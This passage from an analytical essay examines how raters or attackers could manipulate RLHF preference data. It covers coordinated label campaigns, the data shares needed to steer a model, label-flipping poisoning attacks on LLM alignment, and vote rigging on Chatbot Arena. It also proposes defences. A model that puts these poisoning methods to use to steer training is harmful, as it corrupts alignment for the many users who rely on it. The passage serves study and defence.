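| Text only, software developer | 10% | 5% | 1,250 |

So the 10% is a share of one job category, and it applies only to members who can't change the tags. Raters supply labels, so the top row is at least as relevant to them. The text-only groups also had more limited success, since the model included the chosen tag among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first.

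It would be just as wrong to conclude that half a percent of raters can control a chatbot. The group taught the model to respond to a mark that hardly anyone else used, and it did not have to change how the model treated ordinary résumés. Hardt and colleagues' theory explains why this makes such a difference. If the learner fits its data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi,$$

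where α is the group's share of the data, ξ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data, and Δ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly that data contradicts the group. Take the worst case for the group, with Δ at 1. If the signal occurs once in 10,000 examples, a group with 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If it occurs in one example in ten, the same guarantee requires half of all the data.

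In RLHF, a small group could similarly outnumber honest raters on an obscure topic that few others label, but not on abortion or tax. Paid raters usually can't choose their prompts, so they would have trouble concentrating their labels on one topic. Users could do so because they write their own prompts, and Cai and Li point out that having experts check each one would be impractical at scale.

Hardt and colleagues also study groups that want to change the model on ordinary data. When the training loss is convex, as it is for a reward model with linear rewards, a group can bring about a chosen target model if its share of the data is

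$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_0\rVert+\lVert g_1\rVert}.$$

Here $g_0$ is the average push that other people's data exerts on the target model, and $g_1$ is the opposing push from the group's data. Suppose a group wants a model that answers A and B equally often, and its members always mark B. The group needs 2% of the data if 51% of other people's labels favour A, 9% if 55% do, and a third if 75% do.

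Members who prefer B are being honest when they mark it. The easiest way for a group to steer a model may therefore be to recruit more people who share its views and have them label honestly. Even a strategyproof method would not prevent this, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a fixed set of voters.

### Holding a group together

A group that is large enough to succeed still has to persuade people to join. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, taking part costs a person c, success is worth S to each member, and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit without doing anything. Joining is worthwhile only if

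$$S > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If taking part costs 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit (γ = 0.5), taking part is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 0.2. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, success has to be worth more than 2. A freelancer who leaves the mark off her résumé doesn't get the favourable tag, so γ is low. But everyone uses the same chatbot, so an activist who never labels anything still gets nearly all the benefit of her allies' work. Free riding should therefore be a bigger problem for groups that want to change a shared model, unless members enjoy taking part or someone pays them.

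Members also have to follow the same plan. Karan and Vincent (2025) found in *Sync or Sink* that enough noise in how members carry out the plan can reduce a group's success. Rival groups can do more damage. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports experiments on text classification and recommendations in which some groups that succeeded almost every time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives bounds that a group can calculate from partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans, but these too are for classifiers. A chatbot's answers on a divisive political question would probably attract organised groups on both sides.

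Developers could also limit what a group can achieve. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a cap for groups of people who share a favourite response. If a group makes up a share w of the raters, then however its members label, the model may give their favourite with probability at most

$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2,\qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1,\quad \gamma_1>0.$$

In the strictest version, $\gamma_1$ is 1 and a tenth of the raters can never get their favourite response more than 10% of the time. With $\gamma_1$ at one-half, the same group's limit is 55%. Kim and colleagues show that RLHF without a drift penalty meets no version of this cap, because it always gives the response with the highest Borda count. When responses are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the labels can change how often one is given from never to always. Their own method satisfies the cap. The cap limits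 how over-represented a group can become, but it doesn't stop individual raters from gaining by lying.

### Careless raters and attackers

Many more experiments study careless raters, who click without reading, and attackers, who want to make a model harmful or useless. Neither is the theorem's usual subject, and a careless rater isn't trying to get any particular result. An attacker could count as a voter with unusual preferences, but in some of these studies the attacker changes other people's labels, which a voter in the theorem can't do.

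Researchers imitate careless raters by reversing randomly chosen labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) did this to 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a set of safety comparisons. Every training method it tested got worse as the share rose, and ordinary direct preference optimization was highly sensitive. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives less weight to labels that look wrong, reports a more encouraging result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 comparisons. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, its model won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against one trained in the ordinary way on the original labels. The method might also beat ordinary training on clean data, which could explain some of that lead.

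Neither result tells us much about strategic raters, because random errors partly cancel out and deliberate ones don't. Suppose 55% of labels favour A over B. If a share ρ of all labels is reversed at random, the share that favours A becomes

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\rho)\times 0.05.$$

If 55% of labels favour A and a random 30% of all labels are reversed, A keeps a majority of 52%. A group that reverses only labels in A's favour can produce a tie by changing 5% of all labels. A training method could therefore cope well with 30% careless labels and still fail when a much smaller number of false labels all favour the same option.

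Careless raters can also make a strategic group more powerful. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A's share falls to 53%, and the group then has to change only 3% of labels to produce a tie. Similarly, when Hardt and colleagues randomised a small fraction of the résumé tags, the text-only strategy became much better at controlling the model's top prediction.

Ordinary labels may already contain many errors. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to check two public datasets of human comparisons, and the model's choices differed from 25% of the labels in one and 20% in the other. Reversing those labels before training gave better results than leaving them alone, which suggests that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But a check like this can't distinguish an error from a sincere minority opinion or a strategic lie. In the reliability-weighting experiment, the researchers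 had reversed at most half of the labels that the method flagged.

Researchers who study attacks look at which labels matter most. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that for a simple class of models, reversing a label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The earlier formula for training a reward model shows why. Reversing a label changes the sum by exactly the gap between the two scores, and with linear rewards, the resulting change in training depends only on how the two responses differ.

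*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies how few labels an attacker could flip to redirect a model. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is the platform that runs the training. It finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of them. A rater can falsify only the comparisons she is given, and she usually can't see the rest of the dataset, so studies like these probably overstate what she could do with the same number of labels.

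### Has anyone done it?

People do manipulate other systems that learn from them. Hardt and colleagues mention social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts to keep the algorithm from promoting the originals, and people who built bots to influence a crowdsourced navigation service. So some people will change the data they supply to get a result they want, at least when they can see what the system does with it.

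Public sites that rank chatbots are closer to RLHF. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine a leaderboard that developers care about. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated dishonest voting using about 1.7 million past votes. A few hundred extra votes could raise a chosen model's rank. Votes on comparisons between two other models could also help because all the ratings are linked, just as labels about B, C and D decided whether A came first in an earlier example. The study showed that rigging was feasible, but it did not catch a developer doing it. The votes also changed a ranking rather than training a model.

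In RLHF itself, the closest thing to an admission of strategic rating comes from the contractor mentioned earlier, who sometimes chose the worst output on purpose. The contractor gave no political or strategic reason, so this looks more like sabotage or frustration than an attempt to get a better chatbot. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, groups gained by misreporting, but the researchers chose the false reports. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters. That seems likely for paid work, though they did not measure it.

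The lack of known cases is evidence against manipulation only to the extent that someone would have noticed it. A crude campaign that made a popular chatbot openly favour one party would be hard to miss, because journalists, researchers and millions of users test every release. The absence of such a scandal is fairly good evidence that no group has succeeded on that scale. It is weaker evidence that no group has tried, because a failed attempt would leave no trace in the finished model.

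Small lies could easily go unnoticed. Outsiders can't see the labels, and the company collecting them doesn't know what each rater really thinks. A rater who marks down every answer critical of her party may be lying or may sincerely find those answers worse, and some raters have no settled view to compare with their labels. A company that did find politically motivated labels could quietly delete them and dismiss the rater, and it would have little reason to publicise what it found.

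Contractors have talked to reporters about their pay, their confusing guidelines and colleagues who used AI to do the work. If coordinated political labelling were widespread among them, someone would probably have mentioned it by now, so the lack of such reports is a little more evidence that it isn't. This doesn't apply to ordinary users who choose between two ChatGPT responses, because they have no colleagues who could report them.

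A company could test for strategic labelling without knowing its raters' true opinions. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its raters that their labels will shape a chatbot used by millions, tell the other half that the labels are only for a quality check, and give both halves the same political comparisons. If the first half gave more one-sided labels, the likely cause would be that they believed their labels had influence. Some of them might just be taking more care, so the company should also include comparisons with known right answers to measure care separately.
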